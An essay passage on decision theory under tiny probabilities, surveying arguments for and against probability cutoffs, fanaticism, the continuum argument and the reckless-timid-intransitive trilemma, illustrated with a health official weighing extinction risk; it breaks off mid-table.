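Monton thinks the cutoff is subjective within reason, so different people may have different ones. Rethink Priorities adds that, on his view, each person should use the same cutoff in every context. Subjective cutoffs are fairly plausible for private gambles. Decision theory is partly about helping people get what they want, and if one person would pay $50 to play the coin game and another only $48, neither has to be mistaken.

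The same $2 difference determines whether the health programme goes ahead. Someone who values the game at $48 has a cutoff above 1 in 563 trillion, and therefore ignores a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. Two officials could agree on every probability and on the value of every life, yet one would start the programme and the other would refuse. Both can be right about what they prefer, but which choice is better for the world, counting everyone equally, can't depend on who makes it.

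A subjectivist could claim only that each official acts permissibly. That is coherent, but it no longer ranks outcomes, since it leaves open whether ignoring a risk makes things better or worse. People who put avoiding catastrophe first usually mean that a world with less risk is better. An official also can't adopt the cutoffs of the people who bear the risk, because those people disagree too, and extinction would affect all of them, including those who don't consider the risk negligible.

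Monton derives the cutoff from a judgment about the right price for the game, so the cutoff can't then explain why that price is right. The price also determines the cutoff very imprecisely. Each extra dollar halves the cutoff, so a person who can't decide whether the game is worth $40 or $60 is uncertain about the cutoff by a factor of about a million. Even a cutoff of 10⁻³⁰ would raise the price only to $99.

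### A vague cutoff

The philosopher Martin Peterson illustrated the objection from arbitrariness by asking why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. He answered that the limit is vague, like the one between being bald and not being bald. There are clear cases on both sides and a region in between where nobody can say. He thought this explains why people can't agree about one in a million, though nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible.

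Defenders of a vague cutoff need not name an exact number, but vagueness is a less convincing explanation of the disagreement in the table. People argue about borderline cases of baldness but agree that a man with a full head of hair is not bald. By contrast, a chance of one in a trillion is far below Condorcet's cutoff and about two thousand times Monton's. If the border region covers everything between Buffon's cutoff and Monton's, it includes nearly every risk for which anyone would want a cutoff.

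Beckstead and Thomas also pointed out that no cutoff excludes exactly the gambles people object to. Kosonen explains that if the cutoff is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a guaranteed finite good, however large, is still worse than a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough finite prize. Someone who finds it absurd to sacrifice everything for a slightly smaller chance will find this absurd as well. Kosonen allows that a vague cutoff may ease the problem somewhat. But however vague the cutoff is, some tiny probabilities are clearly above it, and the mugger can use one of those.

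Rethink Priorities also objects to having any cutoff, wherever it is set. Someone choosing between two anti-asteroid missiles with the same cost and payoff will prefer a 50% chance of success to 49%, and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. With a cutoff, they stop caring about such differences once both probabilities fall below it. That is like supposing that the laws of nature change for regions smaller than a breadbox. Matter does behave differently at very small scales, but physicists can explain why, and a defender of cutoffs needs a similar explanation for why rational choice changes at 10⁻¹².

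One possible explanation is that the cutoff works like the significance level in a scientific test. Researchers reject a hypothesis when the data would be sufficiently improbable if it were true. They know this policy will sometimes lead them to reject a true hypothesis, but they accept it because it keeps their errors rare in the long run. Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set a similar convention, and a convention can be useful even if a slightly different one would have worked equally well. However, scientists commonly consider how bad a mistake would be when they choose the level. If the cutoff likewise has to fall as the stakes rise, it will do little to stop enormous stakes from dominating the decision.

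### One chance in a million

Everyday practice gives some reason to think Buffon and Condorcet set their cutoffs too high. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", an online essay, argues that people routinely reduce, mitigate or insure against risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and that others regard this as ordinary prudence rather than giving in to Pascal's mugger. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines nevertheless use planes that can land using only the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off.

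Voting is a similar case. The essay puts a voter's chance of deciding an election at between one and ten divided by the number of voters, so in a large enough electorate the chance is below one in a million. A vote can still be worthwhile, because a better government benefits the whole population. Someone who ignored chances this small would have to reject this reason for voting, and the same reason for signing a petition or joining a protest.

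A defender of cutoffs can answer that these risks are small only for a single flight or a single vote. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a cutoff applied to the whole policy would not exclude the risk of crashes. The essay largely concedes this point and ultimately suggests not dismissing a risk if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

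Its asteroid example is harder to answer this way. The essay estimates the chance of a collision with a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. At that rate, a collision wouldn't become likely for at least 100 million years, yet most people are glad that astronomers watch the sky. They could be wrong, since the money might do more good elsewhere. But according to the essay, that would be because the costs exceed the expected benefits, which we can only find out by counting the risk. These examples are evidence against cutoffs of around one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but not against 10⁻¹² or Monton's number, because nobody takes routine precautions against risks that small.

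### Lundgren and Stefánsson's case against any threshold

Risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson reject any such threshold, whether it limits a risk's probability or its probability multiplied by its severity. They start with two attempts to avoid picking a number, both of which Peterson had already criticised.

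One proposal is that people may ignore an artificial risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are serious, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart. The rule would also allow someone to double the natural risk of extinction.

One proposal is that people may ignore a risk if nobody could later establish scientifically whether the harm had occurred. Sven Ove Hansson showed that this test depends on irrelevant background facts. Suppose three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, one from about zero, one from 1% and one from 10%. Investigators can identify the first substance's victims. For the second, they can tell only that exposure caused about five of every 15 deaths, and for the third, they can't distinguish the effect from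 random variation. Yet all three substances add the same risk. The test would also make every risk of extinction negligible, which is absurd, since no scientists would be left to establish that extinction had occurred.

This leaves Peterson's vague cutoff, which Lundgren and Stefánsson think must at least vary with context. A 10⁻⁴ lifetime risk of death may seem negligible to a community of 100 people, who can expect 0.01 deaths from it. But if 10²⁰ people each face a risk of 10⁻¹², which Peterson thought clearly negligible, about 100 million of them will die.

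A cutoff that varies with the number of people leads to the dilemma of whether to apply it locally or globally. If it applies to one person at a time, a regulator can ignore factory fumes that will kill about ten people, as in the earlier example. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that one would have to apply the cutoff to the whole population over time. To judge whether a new chemical's risk was negligible, a regulator would then have to predict its long-run effects together with those of every other chemical that anyone might introduce later. If the regulator may choose either level, the principle has contradictory implications.

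Even if every good theory of choice is hard to apply, expected value is easier to apply here than a cutoff. Expected deaths add up, so the regulator can estimate those from one chemical without knowing about the others. Under a cutoff, whether that chemical's deaths count at all may depend on the total across all the chemicals.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested that a cutoff might also be justified by the effort it saves people with limited time and information, though he stressed that nobody had shown this for any particular cutoff. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that a cutoff applied globally saves no effort. They add that ignoring tiny risks completely would mean ranking a playground paint with a minute risk of cancer exactly as good as an otherwise identical paint with none, which violates dominance.

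Terje Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The original article had already considered the idea that the threshold might depend on how well people know the probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin known only to have either two heads or two tails both have a one-half chance of landing heads, but we can be much more confident in that probability for the fair coin. Lundgren and Stefánsson argued that if there is a threshold for any level of confidence, the same problems arise at that level.

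Their dilemma changes when the risk is extinction. Dividing humanity into towns doesn't reduce the probability, because all the towns would perish in the same event. But an official can still divide the risk into separate acts or years, each negligible alone. Making the cutoff depend on context also creates a problem. If the cutoff falls in proportion to the number of lives at stake, it becomes a limit on expected deaths, and the mugger can get past it by naming a larger number.

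### A line based on abnormality

Martin Smith's normic rule lets people ignore outcomes that are very abnormal, meaning that they would need a lot of explanation given the evidence, but never a possible result of a random draw. Some ticket in a lottery has to win, so "one of these tickets wins" has an abnormality of zero. A disjunction is as abnormal as its least abnormal part, and each ticket's win is equally abnormal, so each win also has an abnormality of zero.

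Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections raised by Lundgren and Stefánsson. The first is that the rule violates dominance when two options differ only in an abnormal state. Smith is prepared to accept this, but he also offers a way to break the tie by ordinary expected value, as probability discounters do.

They also object that the rule lets people ignore illnesses that are cheap to treat. Diabetes and Addison's disease are abnormal bodily conditions, and early Lyme disease may have no clear symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence in the particular case. Lyme disease needs less explanation if the patient has a tick bite, and good health needs more if the patient has a fever and a rash. Without such evidence, somebody booking a holiday may reasonably ignore the possibility that they have early Lyme disease.

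Their last objection is that the most severe outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. For example, very high levels of radon in building materials are rarer and more dangerous than ordinary levels. Smith answers that a sample isn't hard to explain just because it differs from the average. If the only evidence is that most materials release little radon, a high reading needs no special explanation, so the possibility must be considered. But if someone had tested these materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and one might then ignore that possibility.

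Smith accepts that his rule sometimes ignores extreme disasters, and thinks that it should. In Balfour's example, a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of crashing into an envoy's car, disrupting vital negotiations and starting a nuclear war. In an expected-value calculation, this possibility could outweigh any difference in distance or price. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore it.

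The rule therefore does well with speculative chains of events like this one. It also seems to keep some well-evidenced catastrophes in consideration. If astronomers knew only how often large asteroids strike, an impact next century would need no more explanation than a high radon level. An impact would need more explanation once they had searched the sky and found nothing on a collision course.

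A threshold based on abnormality handles disasters poorly when the failure of any one of several safeguards could cause them. In Smith's example, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof collapses if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so each failure would be abnormal, and the collapse is no more abnormal than a single failure. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of collapsing. A stricter threshold would fix this case, but Smith admits that it looks ad hoc without an independent reason for it. An accidental nuclear war could have the same structure, since every route to it might require some carefully tested system to fail.

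Smith's rule also lets people choose how abnormal a possibility must be before they ignore it. He treats this threshold as adjustable and thinks judgments about particular cases can help set it. He permits people to use ordinary expected value if they prefer. Two officials could therefore both be rational and still reach opposite verdicts on the health programme.

### Reasoning only from knowledge

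The rule of ignoring whatever a person knows to be false, which would let Pascal dismiss the mugger, doesn't mention a probability cutoff, but it may need one. Many philosophers deny that someone can know their lottery ticket will lose merely because the odds are long. If they are right, a player of the St. Petersburg game doesn't know that the coin won't land tails 50 times in a row, so the rule doesn't exclude that outcome, and the game keeps its infinite expected value. If such knowledge is possible, Kosonen argues, some probability, perhaps vague or dependent on context, must be high enough for it. That probability would then serve as a cutoff.

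The rule also shares a weakness with probability cutoffs. Kosonen concludes that people who follow the rule are open to money pumps. In Kosonen's example, one lottery ticket pays a great prize for seven correct numbers and another pays a modest prize for at least five. The holder of the second ticket knows that the first would lose, but doesn't know that their own will. If they get five numbers right, they can swap tickets. By then they may no longer know that the first ticket would lose, so the swap may look attractive, although beforehand it looks like exchanging a ticket with some value for a worthless one.

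How the rule treats catastrophes depends on how strict the standard for knowledge is. On a relaxed standard, the shopper knows that a trip to the shops won't start a nuclear war, but most people would also claim to know that no giant asteroid will strike this century, and they would have to stop paying for asteroid defence. On a strict standard, the asteroid counts, but it is doubtful that Pascal knows the mugger has no magic powers. A middle position might treat the asteroid like a lottery ticket, since statistics are the main reason for expecting it to miss, while allowing Pascal to know that magic isn't real. This gives the verdicts most people want, but it relies on a disputed view about lotteries.

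### Estimates too unreliable to use

A reader commenting on the essay about one-in-a-million risks proposes that tiny probabilities should count if solid evidence supports them. On this view, if a good statistical model showed that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing an extinction by asteroid, we should take that figure at face value. The mugger's figure, however, is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

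Hayley Clatterbuck develops a similar idea for Rethink Priorities. A gambler who knows that a roulette wheel is fair knows that the chance of a 12 is 1 in 38. In an unfamiliar casino, the gambler also has to guess whether the wheel is fair. The mugger's case is like the unfamiliar casino, but with hardly any evidence to guide the guess. Clatterbuck compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide but can't distinguish 10.4 from 10.6. Similarly, weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%.

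Monton had already argued that people's tiny probabilities are too imprecise to guide choice. If Pascal refuses to pay one mugger $1 for a promised $1 billion, perhaps another will offer $2 billion. Whether he should refuse might then depend on whether the chance of a second mugger is above or below 1 in 2 billion, and his evidence isn't precise enough to tell. Clatterbuck concludes that when evidence can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero, people may sometimes treat it as zero. The cutoff then comes from the quality of the evidence, so we need not suppose that the principles of rational choice change at some number.

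It is hard to explain why not knowing a probability is a reason to treat it as zero. Clatterbuck tests the argument on an anti-asteroid missile whose chance of working is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. If building it costs the equivalent of one life and success would save eight billion, it is worth building at any chance above 1 in 8 billion, which is within the range. Rounding down to zero means assuming the missile won't work and not building it. Clatterbuck agrees that this seems reckless, and suggests choosing a higher figure from the range, because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing the planet. But if the figure is chosen according to the stakes, someone who fears a speculative catastrophe can make the same argument.

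Rounding down is more attractive when the errors could go in either direction. The missile might have a one in a billion chance of deflecting the asteroid and a one in five billion chance of falling into the hands of a terrorist who would steer the asteroid towards Earth. Similarly, work intended to prevent an AI catastrophe might hasten one. If we can't tell from the evidence which effect is larger, counting only the possible benefit will distort the decision. The official faces the same problem, since nobody can tell whether a health programme raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁵.

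In such cases the argument supports treating two probabilities as equal when the evidence is too weak to distinguish them, whether they are 0 and 10⁻¹⁵ or 0.01 and 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁵. This is slightly different from setting a small probability to zero, and it provides the cutoff on differences that a strict priority needed. But a long series of acts could still produce an obvious risk, even if each act changes the probability too little to detect.

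Clatterbuck's approach separates catastrophes roughly as one would hope. It lets people disregard the mugger's threat but keeps asteroid risks in the calculation, because astronomers have records of past impacts. It can also keep risks that have no track record. If the evidence about a new technology allows anything from a 0.1% to a 10% chance of disaster, the estimate is very unreliable, but the range excludes zero, so the risk still counts. Clatterbuck acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains, because someone has to decide how unreliable an estimate must be before people may round it down. And if people may round down whenever the range includes zero, they need a reason to exclude zero. Otherwise, someone who always gives a little credence to a theory on which the disaster is impossible could ignore any risk.

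## Does refusing long shots force worse choices somewhere along the way?

People can think some chances are too small to justify giving up a sure good, even if they don't know where the line falls. The continuum argument, which Nick Beckstead set out in 2013, is meant to show that anyone who refuses every extreme long shot must also, at some point, turn down a trade that looks excellent.

The first prospect in a sequence saves one life for sure. Each later prospect is 1% less likely to succeed than the one before it, but saves ten times as many lives if it succeeds. A failed attempt saves nobody.

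| Steps taken | Probability of success | Lives saved by a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 100 |
| 69 | Just under ½ | 10⁶⁹ |
| 2,750 | Just under 10⁻¹² | 10²⁷⁵⁰ |
| 3,437 | Just under 10⁻¹⁵ | 10³⁴³⁷ |

A 99% chance of saving ten people seems better than saving one for sure, and each later step again offers to save ten times as many people at 99% of the previous probability. Betterness is transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. If it is transitive and every step is an improvement, the last prospect is better than the first. It would then be better to let someone die for a chance of less than one in a quadrillion of saving a vast number of people. More steps would make the chance as low as anyone likes, so the argument leads to fanaticism. At each step, it needs only some prize large enough to make up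 for a slightly lower probability, so it doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value.

The argument also works for losses, running from one certain death to a minute chance of an astronomical number of deaths, with each step making things worse. But it proves less about existential catastrophe than it seems to. If a catastrophe would cause 10²⁰ deaths, tenfold steps starting from one death reach that number after only 20 steps, when the probability is still about 82%. To get from 1,000 certain deaths to a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of 10²⁰ deaths in 3,437 steps, each step can raise the death toll by only about 1.15%. It is far from obvious that a 1.15% larger disaster always outweighs a 1% cut in its probability, and someone who accepts this at every step is very close to weighing risks by expected value. So the argument gives the official a reason to think that some disaster would be bad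 enough to rule out the health programme at a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, but not that human extinction would be.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a deathbed version, in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good on its own, but making 50,000 of them looks mad, because the final ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Its holder dies that night.

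The general result is a trilemma: every theory of how good prospects are must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes lets a slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the payoff. More exactly, however strictly we define "slight", there are a payoff *x*, a probability *p* and a slightly lower probability *q* such that *x* with probability *p* is no worse than any finite payoff with probability *q*. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

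The proof follows the devil's sequence, but if the reductions got smaller and smaller, the probability might approach one half without ever passing it. The definition of timidity prevents this, because once the probability is close enough to one half, one slight reduction brings it exactly there and another takes it below.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to others, though they aren't inclined to accept it. The devil's game illustrates the problem. Someone who likes every trade but prefers the first ticket to the last would pay to swap the last ticket for the first, and could then repeat the same trades.

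Recklessness conflicts with dominance reasoning. For any payoff *x₀*, a reckless theory guarantees a payoff *x₁* such that a one-half chance of *x₁* is better than *x₀* for sure, a payoff *x₂* such that a one-quarter chance of *x₂* is better than *x₁* for sure, and so on. A gamble that pays *xₙ* if a coin first lands heads on toss *n* is then better than every one of its possible payoffs. Someone who learns the result of their gamble will always wish they had another gamble of the same kind instead, even though the two were equally good beforehand. The St. Petersburg game has the same feature, but this argument does not assume that expected values measure how good a gamble is.

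Reckless people must also prefer any positive chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff, because they already prefer some finite payoff at that chance to the guaranteed one, and an infinite payoff is better still. Having doubts about recklessness may not help much. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle uncertainty between theories of value by maximising expected utility, giving recklessness any credence makes them reckless.

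Timidity has drawbacks beyond refusing one of the devil's trades. Suppose a theory ranks a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives no lower than a 0.099 chance of saving any number. We can move from the first prospect to one of the second kind in small steps. The first step replaces the 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 0.099 chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.001 chance of saving 999. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller number by one. After a thousand steps, the prospect has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If betterness is transitive, a timid theory must say that at least one of these steps is not an improvement.

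### Where a cutoff breaks the sequence

With a cutoff of 10⁻¹², the sequence of rescues breaks between steps 2,749 and 2,750. At step 2,749, the chance of success is about 1.003 × 10⁻¹², so the prize still counts. The next step makes the prize ten times larger but lowers the chance to about 0.993 × 10⁻¹², so the prize no longer counts. A person with this cutoff accepts 2,749 trades, giving up the sure life for odds of about one in a trillion, but would refuse the next trade however large the prize.

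Cutoffs therefore usually fall on the timid side of the trilemma. Beckstead and Thomas call the result for tail discounting "threshold timidity", meaning that a payoff with a probability just below the cutoff is never better than one with a probability just above it, whatever the two payoffs are. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability one trillionth of a per cent below the cutoff is no better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a per cent higher. The version for harms is worse, because an official who ignores added risks below 10⁻¹² has to rank a 1.001 × 10⁻¹² chance of one death as worse than a 0.999 × 10⁻¹² chance of human extinction.

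Some cutoffs are non-transitive instead. Pairwise state discounting produces circular preferences, and so can a cutoff on changes from what the chooser already has. Barrett (2024), in *In Defense of Moderation*, leans towards a cutoff of the second kind called difference-making discounting, which applies tail discounting to the difference an option makes. But he acknowledges that a trader can use the continuum to exploit people who follow it. Someone who starts with one sure life and treats each new prospect as the baseline for the next will take all 3,437 trades, provided expected value breaks ties. They will then pay to swap back to the sure life, because doing so gains a life almost for certain and gives up only a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of the prize.

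### Inconsistent or absurdly sensitive?

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts that some people will find it easier to reject a step in the sequence than to become fanatics. It therefore adds a dilemma based on a principle called scale independence. Under this principle, if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. If every life is worth as much as any other, the ranking of two gambles shouldn't depend on whether they concern single people or groups of a thousand. The principle would be wrong for money, since a thousandth dollar may be worth less than the first.

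Suppose no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 lives for sure, but a large enough prize at those odds is better than saving one life for sure. If we multiply both that prize and the one life by 1,000 and keep the odds the same, the long shot is no longer better. This violates scale independence, the principle that multiplying everything at stake by the same amount shouldn't change the ranking. Theories that put an upper limit on value or utility avoid fanaticism in this way.

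The alternative is that no prize at one in a trillion is better than any sure good, however trivial. In that case, somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must be two neighbouring probabilities, as close together as we like, such that nothing at the lower one is better than anything at the higher one. A cutoff of 10⁻¹² leads here, as three lotteries show:

| | Prize | Probability |
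|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ lives saved | 0.999 × 10⁻¹² |
| Trifle | One headache cured | 1.001 × 10⁻¹² |
| Slightly likelier long shot | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ lives saved | 1.001 × 10⁻¹² |

The trifle is at least as good as the long shot, because the trifle's probability is above the cutoff and the long shot's is not. The likelier long shot is vastly better than the trifle. Raising the long shot's probability by 0.2% therefore matters at least as much as going from curing one headache to rescuing a number of people that is ten billion digits long. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. He adds that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to tell which side of such a cutoff a prospect falls on.

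Fanatics are sensitive to tiny probabilities too, since raising a chance from zero to 10⁻⁵⁰ can change their decision if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson answers that some chance differs in kind from no chance, and that a fanatic never needs unlimited precision, because for any given prize some probability is usually low enough to ignore. This may not help much in practice, since with 10²⁰ lives at stake an expected-value maximiser still has to judge differences in risk as small as 10⁻¹⁷.

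### Is the breaking point only vague?

The continuum argument depends on the premise that a large enough prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) points out that an opponent of fanaticism can deny this. Barrett tries to explain why the denial seems so unattractive. He would restrict the premise to probabilities that aren't negligible. The sequence then leads to fanaticism only if no single 1% cut turns a non-negligible probability into a negligible one. That seems true of each cut, but if "negligible" is as vague as "bald", we should expect every cut to look harmless even though together they make the probability negligible.

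Treating the cutoff as vague explains the intuitions well. People like the early trades, reject the last prospect when they compare it with the first, and can't say where things went wrong. The view doesn't explain, however, why so much should depend on a vague boundary. Little changes when a man with thinning hair becomes a borderline case of baldness. But in the sequence of rescues, a 1% cut in probability somewhere in the border region has to matter more than any number of lives, even if vagueness makes it impossible to say which cut that is.

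Small steps also cause trouble for one of the main arguments for cutoffs. Nicholas Smith defended ignoring tiny probabilities by arguing that no rule of choice can require infinite precision. Wilkinson replies that, by the same reasoning, a rule allowing people to ignore anything below some small probability *e* would need some tolerance of its own. People could therefore ignore anything below 2*e*, then 3*e*, and eventually everything. This reply applies mainly to those who, unlike Smith, want one cutoff for all lotteries.

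Barrett thinks fanatics need very strong arguments, because their view is so hard to believe and leads to the pursuit of infinite payoffs. He claims that each of their arguments so far either applies to only some cutoff rules or is just as much of a problem for fanatics. Money pumps are his clearest example. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for the St. Petersburg game and can swap it, for a small fee, for a ticket to a slightly better game played with a different coin. The fanatic pays the fee, and the second coin then lands heads, which fixes the prize at some finite amount. The fanatic values the original ticket above any finite amount, so they will pay any price to get it back. Someone with a cutoff gives both tickets a modest finite value, so they don't lose money this way.

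Barrett concludes that fanatics fare worse, because there is no limit to what they can lose. But ordinary bets are enough to exploit people with cutoffs, so neither side seems to have the advantage. He also responds to the objection that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend on remote facts, again by arguing that fanatics have a similar problem.

If the arguments are roughly balanced, a lot depends on how far to trust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson doesn't trust it much, because people handle small probabilities so badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett replies that his own objection to fanaticism has grown stronger with reflection,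 which he wouldn't expect if it were a simple mistake about numbers. Still, these studies are a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who feels sure that a one-in-a-million chance can't matter. They give less reason to doubt our intuition about the mugger, because people who understand how small 10⁻¹⁶ is still want to keep the wallet.

### Small shifts in large risks

In the sequences so far, the alternative to a sure good was a tiny chance of a prize and otherwise nothing. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices rarely look like this. A voter's candidate may already have perhaps a 45% chance of winning, which the vote raises by a minute amount. Work to prevent extinction likewise changes a risk that is already somewhere between zero and one. The usual choice is between slightly improving every possible outcome and moving a little probability from a much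 worse outcome to a much better one.

Someone who dislikes fanaticism should dislike it here too, so Tarsney defines a general form of anti-fanaticism. It requires that, for some improvement and some positive probability, we always prefer making the improvement in every outcome to shifting that much probability, or less, from one outcome to another. This preference must hold however much the two outcomes differ in value and however probable they were to begin with. For example, an official is an anti-fanatic in this sense if they would rather save 1,000 lives than change the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁵, whatever the background risk.

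Tarsney proves that this view is inconsistent with three very weak principles taken together. Acyclicity forbids preferences that run in a circle. Minimal dominance requires us to prefer getting a better outcome for sure to getting a worse one for sure. The third is that there is no best outcome, since any outcome can be made at least a little better, for example by extending a happy life. For the version about losses, the third is that there is no worst outcome.

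The proof is easiest to follow with three equally likely states and an anti-fanatic who always prefers one extra unit of good in every state to a one-third shift in probability. A one-third shift is far too large to count as negligible, but using it keeps the table short.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prospect 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Prospect 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
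| Prospect 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each prospect after prospect 0 adds one unit to the one before it in every state and then takes four units away in a single state. The anti-fanatic thinks the gain outweighs the loss, and so prefers prospect 1 to prospect 0, prospect 2 to prospect 1, and prospect 3 to prospect 2. But prospect 3 gives three units for sure and prospect 0 gives four, so prospect 0 is better by minimal dominance, and the preferences form a circle.

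With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, there are a quadrillion states, and each step could be one of the official's health programmes. Every programme saves 1,000 lives for sure but, in one state, different for each programme, causes a catastrophe that kills 10¹⁸ + 1,000 people. The anti-fanatic prefers to add each programme. After a quadrillion programmes, catastrophe is certain and kills 1,000 more people than the programmes save.

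This resembles the objection that small risks add up, but judging the programmes as a group doesn't answer it. The anti-fanatic's pairwise rankings form a circle even if nobody ever faces the choices in sequence. The third principle is much weaker than the claim that value has no upper limit, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. If one of the three principles has to go, Tarsney thinks acyclicity is the least bad one to give up. If people ignore only probability shifts below 10⁻¹⁵, their rankings need not contain a circle shorter than a quadrillion steps, so a trader would find it hard to exploit them.

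Tail discounting, when applied to final totals, satisfies all three principles and therefore can't be fully anti-fanatical. It gives a tiny reduction in a 50% risk of extinction as much weight as ordinary expected value does. Tarsney also describes quantile discounting, which is fully anti-fanatical. It orders each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and compares two prospects at every percentile, including fractional ones. If one prospect is better over all but a negligible share of the range, the rule ranks it higher, however much worse it is in the rest. This rule would let the official start the health programme at any level of background risk, but it produces cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

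None of this establishes fanaticism. To get even a weak form of it from the same table, Tarsney has to assume both transitivity and completeness, the principle that of any two prospects, one is always at least as good as the other. He doubts completeness, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some prospects unranked. Someone might begin with no view about the table except that prospect 0 is better than prospect 3. They can then choose prospect 1 over prospect 0 and prospect 2 over prospect 1, treating each choice as binding on later ones. These choices commit them to ranking prospect 2 at least as high as prospect 0, which they rank above prospect 3, so they refuse prospect 3 when it comes up.

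This policy only just avoids a certain loss. An official who followed it could approve every health programme except the quadrillionth, by which point the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Tarsney concedes that taking anti-fanaticism as far as consistency allows might be unreasonable, though he thinks it isn't obviously irrational. Someone whose main concern is to avoid catastrophe needs a stronger safeguard than this policy.

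### Refusing to have a theory

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the trilemma has a fourth option, which is to stop treating formal decision theory as the test of whether a choice is rational. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (Schwitzgebel 2024) describes the theory as a simplified model. Physicists rely on quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and people made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years without any formal theory. Schwitzgebel proposes that below some vague threshold of probability, the theory stops working and we may disregard its results. He does not say where the threshold lies because he thinks there is no precise answer.

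In the comments on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they have written down a formula. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. He would take the ten-year ticket and refuse the one for 10⁵⁰⁰ years, but he can't say now what he ought to do in between, because the devil's appearance would force him to rethink so much about the world.

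That attitude to the devil is sensible because nobody expects to meet him. It is harder to maintain for a government that approves health programmes every year. Even if an official refuses to adopt a rule, the programmes they accept and reject will still form a pattern, and Chappell's objection applies to that pattern.

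## Does a cutoff make choices depend on remote facts?

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let seemingly irrelevant facts, or their own uncertainty about them, decide which option is better. An official comparing two health programmes needs to know what they cost and whom they would save, but on this argument the choice could also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which neither programme can change.

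The objection began in population ethics, as a criticism of the view that an outcome is better if the people who ever live in it are better off on average. On this view, a new person improves the world only if their life is better than the average, and the average includes everyone who lived in ancient Egypt. Research on ancient Egypt could therefore bear on whether a couple should have a child. Jefferson McMahan made this point in 1981, though many people credit Derek Parfit with it. The total view, which adds up the value of all lives, avoids the problem because the Egyptians' lives add the same amount to the value of every option.

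For someone who cares impartially about the whole world, each option is a prospect for the total value of history, including the past. Wilkinson argues that once there is risk, adding up value is not enough to ensure that the past cancels out when comparing options. Whether it does depends on the rule for comparing prospects.

### A past of known value

Background independence is the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two prospects never changes how they rank. Stochastic discounting, one of the cutoff rules, violates this principle when outcomes are totals, because it counts gains in steps up from zero and losses in steps down from zero.

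Suppose the cutoff is 2%, and the choice is between saving one life for sure and a 1% chance of saving 300. Each life is worth one unit. The table gives the scores for three possible pasts: one with no net value, one with 500 units of happiness, and one with 500 units of suffering.

| | Past worth 0 | Past worth 500 | Past worth −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life for sure | 1 | 501 | −499 |
| 1% chance of 300 lives | 0 | 500 | −497 |
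| Better option | One life | One life | Long shot |

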